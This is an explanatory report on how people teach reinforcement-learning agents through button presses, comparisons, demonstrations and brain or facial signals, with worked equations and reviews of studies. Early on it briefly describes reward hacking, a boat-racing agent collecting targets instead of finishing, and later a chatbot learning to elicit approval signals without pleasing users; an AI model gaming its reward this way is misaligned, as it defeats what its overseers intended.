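# How people teach reinforcement-learning agents through explicit, implicit and multi-modal signals

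## Teaching signals and how they enter reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually learns to favour actions that score well. Usually a programmer writes the scoring rule in advance. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person supplies some or all of the guidance, for example by pressing a button, naming a better action, or wincing in front of a camera.

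### A robot arm and a can

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and place it at a marked spot. A lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle and some bread are in the way. People watching such an arm usually want it to stay well clear of the obstacles, even if the route takes longer.

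The state is where the arm, the can and the obstacles are at one moment. An action is a small movement of the arm or gripper. The reward is the number the agent receives after each action. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole task. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count towards the total, or return:

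G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and as about 3.5 if it comes ten steps later. A value function predicts this total. The most useful version here is Q(s,a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. A common method, Q-learning, corrects the prediction after every step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

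Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and "max" selects the best action available there. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α sets how far the agent moves the old estimate toward the new one. Over many attempts, the reward for delivering the can spreads back to the movements that led up to it. The agent also has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know. A simple rule is to take the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one occasionally.

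All of this depends on the reward, which is hard to write well. Kim and colleagues tried two hand-written versions. The first rewarded the agent only for finishing the task and penalised collisions. The arm's success rate was still zero in the last third of the 150,000 training steps. The second added a reward for staying near an ideal path, and success rose to 54 per cent on average, with wide variation between runs. But somebody had to work out that path first, and would have to do so again for a different table.

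Neither version specifies a comfortable distance. A programmer could add a penalty for passing within ten centimetres of an obstacle, but would then have to decide how to weigh it against lost time, and whether bread needs as much clearance as a glass bottle. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, describe designers alternating between testing a reward and adjusting it. When a designer misses something, an agent can earn reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one example from the survey, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to hit targets along the course because this earned more reward than heading for the finish.

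### Channel, content and entry point

When a person objects to a robot arm's route, their signal has a channel, content and an entry point. The channel is how the signal travels, such as through a button, a voice or a face. The content is what the signal means. The entry point is the part of the learning program that the signal changes. A phrase like "learning from facial feedback" specifies only the channel.

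Suppose a robot arm has just swung close to a bottle. The person can evaluate the movement ("bad") or give action advice ("go left"). They can also watch two routes and choose the better one, which is a preference comparison, or take the controls and demonstrate a good route. Najar and Chetouani (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, arrange such signals by how much the agent must still work out for itself. After "bad", the agent has to find a good movement by trial and error, whereas "go left" tells it which movement to make. A demonstration shows it a whole sequence of movements, but the person must be able to drive the arm.

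People can convey the same content through different channels. Najar and Chetouani list studies in which a good-or-bad judgement came through a button, speech, gesture, or electroencephalography (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Speech can also carry different kinds of content, such as "no", "go left" or "the second one was better". If speech worked well in an experiment, the reason may therefore be that it carried advice, rather than that the advice was spoken.

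### One press of a "bad" button

The entry point is the least visible of the three. To see what it does, imagine that the arm is holding the can and can either go straight on, close to the bottle, or go round. The agent currently values going straight at 4.5 and going round at 4.2. It goes straight, and the person presses "bad". (The numbers are invented. The learning rate is 0.1, the discount factor 0.9, the task reward for this step 0, and the best value in the next state 5.0.)

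The press can enter as reward. The program turns it into −1 and adds it to the task reward:

R′ = R + Rʰ

Without the press, the new estimate would be 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5, and nothing would change. With the press, it is 3.5. The agent moves a tenth of the way from 4.5 to 3.5, so the value of going straight drops to 4.4, which is still higher than the value of going round. If everything else stays the same, the person has to press four times before going round has the higher value. The penalty also lowers the value of earlier movements that lead the arm into this position.

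A press can instead enter at the value function. The program then treats it as a verdict on the action's long-run worth:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βH(s,a)

H is an estimate of the person's judgement and β is a weight, which usually shrinks as training goes on. If the program counts the press as H = −1 and β is 1, the value of going straight falls at once to 3.5, below that of going round. The argument for this treatment is that a person who presses "bad" has probably already considered where the movement leads, so adding the press to later rewards would count the consequences twice. In support, Najar and Chetouani cite experiments by Knox and Stone, who developed TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's button presses. Results were better when the agent did not add up predicted human feedback over future steps.

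For policy entry, the program changes the probabilities directly:

w ← w + αf ∇ln π(a|s)

Here, w is the policy's adjustable numbers, f is the feedback of −1, and the last term is the direction of change in w that would make the action more likely. Because f is negative, w moves the other way. If the agent had been going straight 60 per cent of the time, one press with a step size of 0.5 lowers that to about 50 per cent.

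Lastly, the press can affect only exploration. The program removes "straight on" from the movements the agent may try in that state. The stored value stays at 4.5, but the arm goes round next time and learns from what happens. This is quick but risky if the person pressed by mistake, because the agent no longer gathers the evidence that would expose the error. Researchers also disagree about the boundaries between entry points. Some authors classify this kind of pruning under policy, while Arzate Cruz and Igarashi classify it as guided exploration because it changes which actions the agent selects without changing the policy.

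However the feedback enters the learning algorithm, the program must solve the credit assignment problem of deciding which movement each button press refers to. People react late, so the arm has moved on by the time they press. Some programs apply each press to a fixed number of past steps, and others pause the agent after every step to give the person time to respond.

Where a signal enters the learning program can decide whether it helps at all. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) compares different entry points for one brain signal in a simulated robot's learning program. The signal came from functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. A classifier, called the decoder, turned each recording from 21 people into an estimate of how good the robot's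 action was. The estimate clearly improved learning when applied to Q-values, helped a little when it set the priority with which the agent replayed stored experience, and made little or no difference as reward. Adding random errors to the decoder's output shrank the gain from Q-values, so the signal itself was probably responsible. However, each learning curve averages only five training runs, and the comparison covers one task and one learning algorithm.

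Brain signals can still be useful as part of the reward. When Kim and colleagues used decoded EEG this way, their arm reached a 39 per cent success rate, whereas the sparse hand-written reward had produced no successes. The comparison agents may explain why this result differs from Santaniello's. Kim's almost never delivered the can, so extra reward had plenty of room to help. Santaniello's already used hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve and copes well with scarce rewards.

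### Explicit, implicit and multi-modal signals

Researchers agree that a button press is explicit. They disagree about "implicit", mostly because they apply different tests.

One way to distinguish implicit from explicit signals is by intent. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) reserve "implicit" for reactions that people do not intend as communication. They told participants only that the camera was recording reactions for research, and they contrast this with earlier experiments that asked people to teach with facial expressions. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) also notes that some supposedly implicit studies are partly explicit, because the participants knew they were meant to teach.

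Explicit and implicit feedback can also be distinguished by form. In *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Li (2024) defines explicit feedback as clear numerical input from a keyboard, mouse or slider. Implicit feedback includes gestures and natural language, so a person who says "no, go left" is giving implicit feedback. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) make a similar division based on whether the program can use the input directly or needs a statistical model to interpret it. They treat intention separately, so their implicit feedback may be entirely deliberate. In *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, Poole and Lee (2021) classify feedback by source, reserving "implicit" for social cues such as tone of voice and using "intrinsic" for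 signals from the brain and body.

Implicit feedback can also mean what a trainer's silence implies, as in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015). If a dog trainer rewards good behaviour and rarely punishes, the dog can infer from a withheld treat that it did something wrong. In 125 of the 227 training sessions they classified, people taught a virtual agent in this way. If a trainer only punished, silence would mean approval. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues look for clues in users' next replies to a chatbot, such as their length and sentiment.

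This report calls a signal explicit if the person sends it to influence the agent, and implicit if the person gives it off without intending to teach. Deliberate speech and gesture are explicit, and so is a frown that a participant makes on instruction. The same frown is implicit if someone makes it involuntarily while watching a robot arm graze a bottle. Both frowns need a camera and a decoder, but only the instructed one requires the person to do any teaching. An implicit signal can become explicit during a session, since someone who notices the arm responding to their face may start to exaggerate their expressions. The report describes silence simply as silence, without classifying it as explicit or implicit. Multi-modal teaching combines signals from two or more channels, such as a spoken "there" with a pointing hand.

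### What a signal costs and what it yields

The distinction matters because implicit signals could make teaching less work. A person who rated every step of the arm's training would make 150,000 judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this effort the main obstacle to having people supply reward directly, and adds that learning stalls while the agent waits for an answer. People also tire, and Akalin and Loutfi (2021) report in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* that teachers give less feedback as training goes on and praise more than they punish.

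Cui and her co-authors expect implicit feedback to carry less information in a given time than explicit feedback, but at no additional cost to the person. That is true of the teacher's effort. It leaves out other costs, and a fair comparison between signals has to include all of these:

- the teacher's time
- the teacher's effort, including fatigue
- equipment, such as a camera, an eye tracker or an EEG cap
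- calibration, meaning the recordings needed to fit a decoder to a task or a person
- errors, both the person's and the decoder's
- privacy, since a recording of a face, voice or brain can reveal much more than an opinion about a robot.

Decoder errors are often large. In Santaniello and colleagues' experiment, the decoders that sorted actions into two classes had F1 scores between 0.67 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect.

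The benefits of a teaching signal are the information it carries, how fast the agent learns, and how well it performs in the end. Signals differ in information because the word "bad" distinguishes between only two possibilities, while naming one of eight movements distinguishes among eight. Learning speed and final performance need not go together, since a signal may save thousands of attempts early in training without changing how well the agent finally performs.

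### Kinds of study

Theoretical work derives what a signal could reveal about a person's goal if the person behaved as a formal model assumes. Experiments with simulated teachers replace the person with a program that gives feedback according to a known rule, so researchers can repeat them thousands of times and set the teacher's error rate exactly. These experiments show whether an algorithm can learn from such feedback, but not whether people give it.

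Studies that replay recorded signals include the noise of real data, but the people recorded never saw the agent learn. The EEG data in Kim's study came from 12 volunteers who had watched a robot make errors in an earlier experiment. The 39 per cent success rate therefore shows that a signal of that quality can train the arm, but not that seeing a can pass too close to a bottle would evoke such a signal.

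In a live study, the person watches the agent change and reacts to it. This matters because, as Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report, people adjust their feedback to the agent's progress, sometimes praising it more as it improves and sometimes less. Live studies are slow and usually small, and most take place in a laboratory.

Deployed products supply signals from people using them for their own purposes, often in very large numbers. Researchers have little control over who responds or why, and an agent can learn to elicit the signal without pleasing the user. Pang and colleagues improved a chatbot using signals from its users' replies, but found that some of those signals also led to more responses with undesirable properties.

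## Theory: what a signal can reveal about a person's goal

When a person pushes a robot arm away from a bottle, the agent can learn what the person wants from the push only if its program contains a rule connecting goals to pushes. Different rules lead to different conclusions from the same push. Most theoretical work uses a single rule, and its results depend on how well that rule describes people.

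### A signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice. The person has a set of options C, such as pressing a button or leaving it alone. A grounding function ψ matches each option to a behaviour of the robot, meaning a whole path from start to finish. The person tends to choose the option whose behaviour earns the most reward under their own goal, and a rationality coefficient β sets how reliably they do so:

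P(c | r) = exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

Here r is the reward function that describes the person's goal, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always chooses the best option when β is large. This rule, called Boltzmann rationality, is also common in psychology and economics.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential formula by supposing that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. Many patterns of choice would produce that average. They show that the formula gives the pattern with the highest entropy, which builds in no further assumptions about the person. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β. Their result is a good reason to use the formula when a designer knows nothing else about someone, but it is not evidence that people choose this way.

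A preference comparison is the simplest case. The options are two behaviours, A and B, and each stands for itself. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(β·r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. Developers commonly use it to train a reward model, a program that learns from human signals to predict how good a behaviour is. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so a careless person with strong preferences can give the same pattern of answers as a careful person with weak ones.

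In a demonstration, the options are all the paths the person could have shown, so the formula sums over all of them. In a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given the arm. The grounding function smoothly bends the arm's planned path so that it passes through the point where the person pushed the arm. The program then compares the bent path with those that other pushes would have produced.

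With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing stands for the path so far followed by standing still, and doing nothing stands for the rest of the planned path:

P(off | r) = exp(β·r(stopped)) / [exp(β·r(stopped)) + exp(β·r(planned))]

A press is evidence that the arm's next movements would have been worse than no movement, but it doesn't show which of those movements the person objected to.

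This framework treats even a press of a "bad" button as a comparison. Because people reward and punish relative to their expectations, Jeon and colleagues interpret "bad" as a preference for the path the person expected over the one the robot took. The program then has to estimate which path the person expected.

The "implicit" in their title refers to options that nobody lists for the person, as in a demonstration, but the formula can also cover signals that people give without intending to teach. If a robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a spotless carpet, the carpet's condition suggests that people have avoided walking on it. An involuntary frown fits the formula less well because the person doesn't choose it. A program could still treat frowning and not frowning as two options, but β would then have to account for noise from the face and the camera as well as from the person's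 judgement.

### Updating on one answer

Suppose a person cares more about either clearance or speed, and the arm's program assigns the two goals equal probability. It shows them route A, a wide detour, and route B, which passes close to the bottle. A is worth 2 more than B if the person wants clearance, and 1 less than B if they want speed. The person picks A.

With β = 1, someone who wants clearance picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88, and someone who wants speed picks it with probability 1/(1 + e), or 0.27. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wants clearance rises from 0.5 to

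0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) ≈ 0.77

With β = 0.2, the two probabilities of picking A are 0.60 and 0.45, and the same answer raises the probability of clearance only to 0.57. More answers would help, but such a person will not pick A every time. If they want clearance, about 19 of their answers supply, on average, as much evidence as one answer from a person with β = 1.

Xing (2026) shows in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that when people pay little attention, so that β is small, the information in each answer falls with β². The number of answers needed to tell which behaviour is better grows as 1/(β²δ²), where δ is the difference in reward. For a difference of 1 and an error rate of at most 5 per cent, Xing's bound requires at least 4 answers when β = 1 and at least 82 when β = 0.2.

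### Many weak signals or a few strong ones

A frown or a brain response has to pass through a decoder, which adds errors of its own. Information theory describes the simplest such decoder as a noisy binary channel: a "good" or "bad" goes in, and with probability p the opposite comes out. If both kinds of error are equally likely, each signal can carry at most

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

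An error-free answer carries 1 bit and a coin flip carries none. A decoder with 70 per cent accuracy carries at most about 0.12 bits per signal, and one with 90 per cent accuracy at most about 0.53. (Santaniello and colleagues' two-class decoders were probably closer to the lower figure.)

These limits assume that "good" and "bad" are equally common, but a competent robot makes few mistakes. If only one movement in ten is bad, the decoder with 70 per cent accuracy carries about 0.04 bits per signal, and nearly four out of five of its "bad" readings are false alarms.

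By the capacity figures, five signals that are each 70 per cent accurate could together carry more information than one that is 90 per cent accurate. Reaching capacity, however, requires a sender who encodes a message across many signals, and a person wincing at a robot isn't doing that. With a simple majority vote, it takes nine independent readings at 70 per cent to match a single reading at 90 per cent. The weaker signals may still be worth using if the person gives all nine without effort but would have to stop and think to give the stronger one.

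The vote works only because the errors are independent, so some cancel others. If the decoder mistakes a look of concentration for a frown, it will make the same mistake each time the person concentrates, and nine readings will be no better than one. If people concentrate hardest when the arm does something delicate and correct, more data will make the agent more confident that delicate movements are bad. The same problem affects any program that multiplies the probabilities of several signals, because multiplying them treats each signal as independent evidence about the goal.

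A binary decoder that is wrong 90 per cent of the time has the same capacity as one that is right 90 per cent of the time, because a program that knew about the errors could reverse every reading. Systematic errors cause problems when the program has the wrong model of them.

### Comparisons, demonstrations and corrections without noise

Some uncertainty about a goal remains even with unlimited, error-free data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much remains for several kinds of signal. For example, if a programmer multiplies every reward by ten, the best path stays the same, so an agent cannot infer the scale from a perfect demonstrator's behaviour. The same holds if the programmer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Such ambiguity is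 harmless if the agent needs only the best policy for the same task, because the same actions are best under every reward function that fits the data.

Skalse and colleagues also rank sources of data by ambiguity. One source is less ambiguous than another if it can distinguish every pair of reward functions that the other can, plus at least one more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) proves results of this type about comparisons. Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose what to show a learner.

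Their propositions assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as clearance and time. The teacher knows the weights w, never makes a mistake, and can give unlimited signals of one kind. Each signal then yields one or more constraints:

w · [Φ(preferred path) − Φ(other path)] ≥ 0

Φ is a path's feature totals, with later steps discounted. Each constraint rules out the weight vectors on one side of a plane through the origin. The ambiguity is the volume of the remaining weight vectors of length 1 or less.

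Under these assumptions, comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity about the person's goal than demonstrations, corrections or presses of a stop button. A demonstration shows that the best path is at least as good as any other from the same starting point, and a teacher could show the same by comparing that path with each of the others. A full set of comparisons therefore rules out every goal that demonstrations rule out. Comparisons can also rank two poor paths. A perfect demonstrator always steers round both the bread and the bottle, so their demonstrations may never reveal which would be worse to hit.

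The argument about corrections is similar, except that the extra information comes from comparing paths with different starting points. For the stop button, the extra information comes from features that do not appear on the stopped path.

These results are weaker than they may sound, because the proofs assume that at least one of the extra comparisons rules out weights that the other signals leave open, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They also assume that a teacher can compare any two paths. If every path started in the same place, corrections could supply the same constraints as comparisons, so comparisons would have no advantage.

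The order changes when a person answers only a few questions. Larian and colleagues simulated between 1 and 20 random queries of each kind in a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of queries. Comparisons came close only from about 15 queries onwards, while corrections and stops levelled off at much higher ambiguity. One demonstration supplies many constraints because it sets the chosen action against all the alternatives at each step, whereas a comparison supplies only one. Jeon and colleagues had found a similar pattern in simulations, where demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were better for refining the estimate later. Both results are measured per query, though, and moving a robot arm through a task can take a person much longer than choosing between two videos.

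Comparisons can again be more informative than demonstrations when people make mistakes. Larian and colleagues leave noisy feedback to future work, and under their constraints a single wrong answer can permanently rule out the true weights. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated noisy feedback in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They found that demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β, even when β was the same for both. At low β, an error-prone demonstrator chooses almost at random among a huge number of paths, most of which reveal little about the goal. With a comparison, the program can narrow the choice to two paths that differ in something important.

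So the propositions do not establish that comparisons are the best way to teach a robot. A person who gives a few careful demonstrations may convey more than one who answers the same number of comparisons, but comparisons may be better if demonstrating is difficult and the person makes many mistakes. Researchers have also tested these and other types of feedback with programs as teachers. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, added increasing amounts of noise to the feedback.

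What feedback can reveal also depends on the environment in which the person gives it. Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave doubts that only another environment would resolve. If a robot arm works only at tables without glass, its owner's answers will never reveal how much they worry about glass. In the paper's grid worlds, a program that first chose informative layouts and then informative queries learned rewards that led to no loss of performance on unseen layouts, while queries spread at random gave worse results. In a second simulated task, avoiding lava, random stop signals worked better than random comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two randomly chosen paths seldom differed in whether they touched it.

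### When the program misjudges the person

Programs rarely measure β. According to Ghosal and colleagues, earlier work often left it out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback.

In the two-route example, suppose the person wants clearance but answers carelessly, with β = 0.2, and so picks A about six times in ten. A program with β set to 1 multiplies the odds of clearance by 3.3 after each A and divides them by 6.1 after each B. It treats B as strong evidence against clearance because a careful person who wanted clearance would pick B only 12 per cent of the time. After six As and four Bs, it puts the probability of clearance at 47 per cent, slightly lower than before the first answer. With β set correctly to 0.2, the same answers would have raised the probability to 61 per cent.

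Underestimating β does less harm than overestimating it. If the person's β is really 1, they pick A about nine times in ten. A program that assumes 0.2 then gives clearance a probability of about 90 per cent, which is too cautious but leans in the right direction.

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulations and proved three results that help to explain it:

- If the person never errs, the true reward is among the best-fitting explanations whatever value of β the program assumes.
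- The higher the assumed β, the more confident the program becomes.
- When the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

They therefore recommend guessing a low β when no good estimate is available. It is better to measure β by asking people to pursue a goal already given to the program and counting their errors. In a small study of seven people, this improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the program also chose which kind of feedback to request. However, it may be hard to get people to adopt an artificial goal outside a laboratory. A single β also cannot account for a person tiring or learning during a session, two of the changes that Metz and colleagues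 include in their formal description of the person giving feedback.

Some errors are systematic. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, or people who cared mostly about the most intense moments, a fitted β still improved on the default. It did not help with over-optimistic people, and for all these biases it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one of its examples, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to them.

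The program can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also saw a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts. In simulations, some mistakes of this kind made no difference on average. But when the best option was one that only the robot had considered, the robot could learn the opposite of the person's goal. The arm faces a similar risk if it treats silence as approval from someone who did not see the stop button.

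Another problem is that people's attention varies from one question to the next. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the two behaviours are about equally good from those that are hard because an important difference is easy to miss. Both produce answers close to 50–50, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns both a small difference in reward.

This can reverse a ranking. For example, three behaviours, X, Y and Z, might have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People choose X over Y 60 per cent of the time, and X over Z equally often, but they choose Y over Z 88 per cent of the time because Z's flaw is obvious next to Y. The majority chooses the better behaviour in every pair. Yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons ranks Y above X, because Y beats Z much more often than X does. Collecting more answers of the same kind only increases the statistical confidence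 in the wrong order.

Xing looked for such inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. If one score per chatbot explained the votes, the log odds would cancel around any loop of comparisons, such as X against Y, Y against Z and Z against X. The part that did not cancel made up 4.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 2.5 per cent expected from chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and it could also arise from pooling voters with different tastes.

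How large can the damage from a slightly wrong model of the person be? In the worst case, very large. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. But their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the program happened to observe, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove a more reassuring result:

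expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

Here c is a positive constant, and the error in the model is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and actual behaviour. The bound requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters. Roughly, as a parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. Many simulated biases satisfied this condition, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it. Where the condition holds, improving the model of the person lowers the upper bound on the error in the inferred reward.

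### What the time taken to answer can add

A comparison reveals which behaviour someone prefers but little about how strongly. The time they take to answer can help, without extra effort from them. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a model in which evidence builds up, with random fluctuations, at a rate equal to the difference in reward. The person answers when the evidence reaches one of two thresholds, so large differences tend to produce quick answers. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response time as a sign of preference strength and aims to learn from fewer comparisons.

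Xing estimated the value of this signal from recordings of 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Over 31,854 trials, each choice carried 0.33 bits about the difference between the bars, including its direction. About the size of the difference alone, the choice carried only 0.0001 bits, while the response time carried 0.035. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Sensitivity to the same difference varied sixfold between people, which is another reason not to assume one β for everyone. But the task tested perception rather than preference, so response times may be less informative when people judge a robot's behaviour or a chatbot's answer.

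## Experiments with simulated teachers

Training a single agent can take thousands of judgements, and comparing two algorithms fairly requires training many agents. A program can supply those judgements with little effort and apply the same rule to each algorithm. For this reason, *CueLearner* (2025), which trains agents at billiards and navigation, uses programs as teachers and human feedback only in a final test on a real robot.

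Researchers also know a simulated teacher's goal, because they chose the reward function or policy that determines its answers. They can hide the true reward from the agent during training and use it afterwards to measure how well the agent learned. When a person gives a surprising answer, researchers often cannot tell whether it is a mistake or an unusual preference.

### How a program makes mistakes

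Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a standard set of simulated teachers for preference comparisons. The perfect version adds up the true reward in two short clips of behaviour and picks the clip with the higher total. Each of the others departs from it in one way:

- One chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so its answers are close to random when the totals are close.
- One reverses a tenth of its answers.
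- One gives each step 10 per cent less weight than the step after it, like a person who mostly remembers the end. In a 50-step clip, the first step would count for less than 1 per cent as much as the last.
- One calls a tie when the totals are close.
- One declines to answer when neither clip is good enough.

Lee and colleagues tried two algorithms on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks. Both learned fairly well from perfect answers, ties and refusals, but often did badly when the teacher reversed answers or chose by the Boltzmann rule. With a four-legged robot, ties and refusals worked better than a perfect answer to every question, perhaps because a forced choice between two almost equal clips teaches the agent a difference that hardly matters. The experiments introduced errors one at a time, whereas real people can make several at once.

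### Policy shaping

Many early programs turned "good" into a reward such as +1, and somebody had to choose the number. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), instead treated each label as evidence about which action is right. Suppose that labels are correct with probability C, and that d is the number of "good" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "bad" ones. Then

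P(action is right) = Cᵈ / (Cᵈ + (1 − C)ᵈ)

If feedback is right 70 per cent of the time and an action has three more "good" labels than "bad", this gives

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343 / 0.370 ≈ 0.93

Ten "good" labels and seven "bad" ones give the same 0.93, because only the difference between the two counts matters. If C is 0.5, the result is always 0.5, so the labels have no effect.

The agent then multiplies this probability by its own estimate from experience. Suppose a robot arm estimates from experience that going straight on has a 60 per cent chance of being best and going round has a 40 per cent chance. Going round has three more "good" labels than "bad", and going straight on has no labels. If exactly one of the two is right, the labels imply a 93 per cent chance that it is going round and a 7 per cent chance that it is going straight on. After multiplying and rescaling, the arm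 goes round nearly 90 per cent of the time.

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. A person marked the best action in each state beforehand, and a program supplied these labels with a chosen frequency and accuracy. Scores were scaled so that 0 matches learning without feedback and 1 is the maximum. With a correct label after every action, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, compared with 0.54 and 0.11 when the labels were used as reward. With correct labels on only a tenth of actions, it still scored 0.21 and 0.16. When every action received a label but only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, policy shaping no longer helped, and using the labels as reward made learning in Pac-Man worse than having no feedback, with a score of −0.47. When half the actions received labels with 80 per cent accuracy,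 a method that used the labels as a bonus when choosing actions beat policy shaping in Pac-Man, 0.25 to 0.13.

The agent also needs a value for C, the trainer's accuracy. When the true value was 0.8, assuming 0.55 wasted most of the feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in these games, though Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse final policy when labels are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) instead estimates C for each trainer. Its Pac-Man trainers were programs rather than people, and one test used eight of them, with accuracies from 0.2 to 0.9. Estimating their accuracy worked better than assuming a fixed value, and a trainer that was always wrong became as useful as one that was always right. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, extended the method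 with a neural network, again in simulation.

In the 2013 experiment, some states had several equally good actions, but the method assumes that the teacher recognises only one. Griffith and colleagues therefore added a small penalty to all but one of these actions, a change to the game that matters for what happened later with people.

### Six kinds of feedback from one program

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* compares six kinds of feedback on the same tasks. For each task, the researchers trained expert agents, saved copies at different stages of training, and recorded 10,000 clips of up to 50 steps. A program then turned these recordings into feedback.

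| Feedback | How the program generates it | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Divides the range of returns into ten equal bands, scored 1 to 10 | To match the score |
| Comparison | Picks the clip with the higher return, leaving out near-ties | To rank that clip higher |
| Demonstration | Lets an expert agent act from a saved starting point | To rank the expert above random behaviour |
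| Correction | Pairs a clip with an expert's better attempt from the same starting point | To rank the expert's attempt above the original |
| Description | Groups similar state-action pairs and gives each group its average reward | To match the average |
| Descriptive preference | Picks the group with the higher average reward | To rank that group higher |

For ratings and descriptions, training minimises the squared difference between the given score and the model's prediction. For the other four feedback types, it minimises −log P(preferred over other), where P is the Bradley-Terry probability calculated from the predicted rewards. A new agent then learned from the trained reward model alone. The ten tasks included making six simulated bodies move, sweeping an object into a target area with a robot arm, and solving three driving problems.

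In three tasks, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, agents trained on feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, except in Swimmer, where demonstrations did. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons across the tasks.

That is weak evidence for asking people to describe rather than compare, because a description here is the average true reward for one of 10,000 small groups of similar situations. Such descriptions come close to handing over the reward function, and it is hard to imagine a person producing them. With less feedback, comparisons also kept more of their value than ratings and descriptions did. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) acknowledges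 that its own simulated labels may be similarly hard for people to provide. It uses exact returns, which are easy to learn from, but people find it easier to rank things or call them good or bad.

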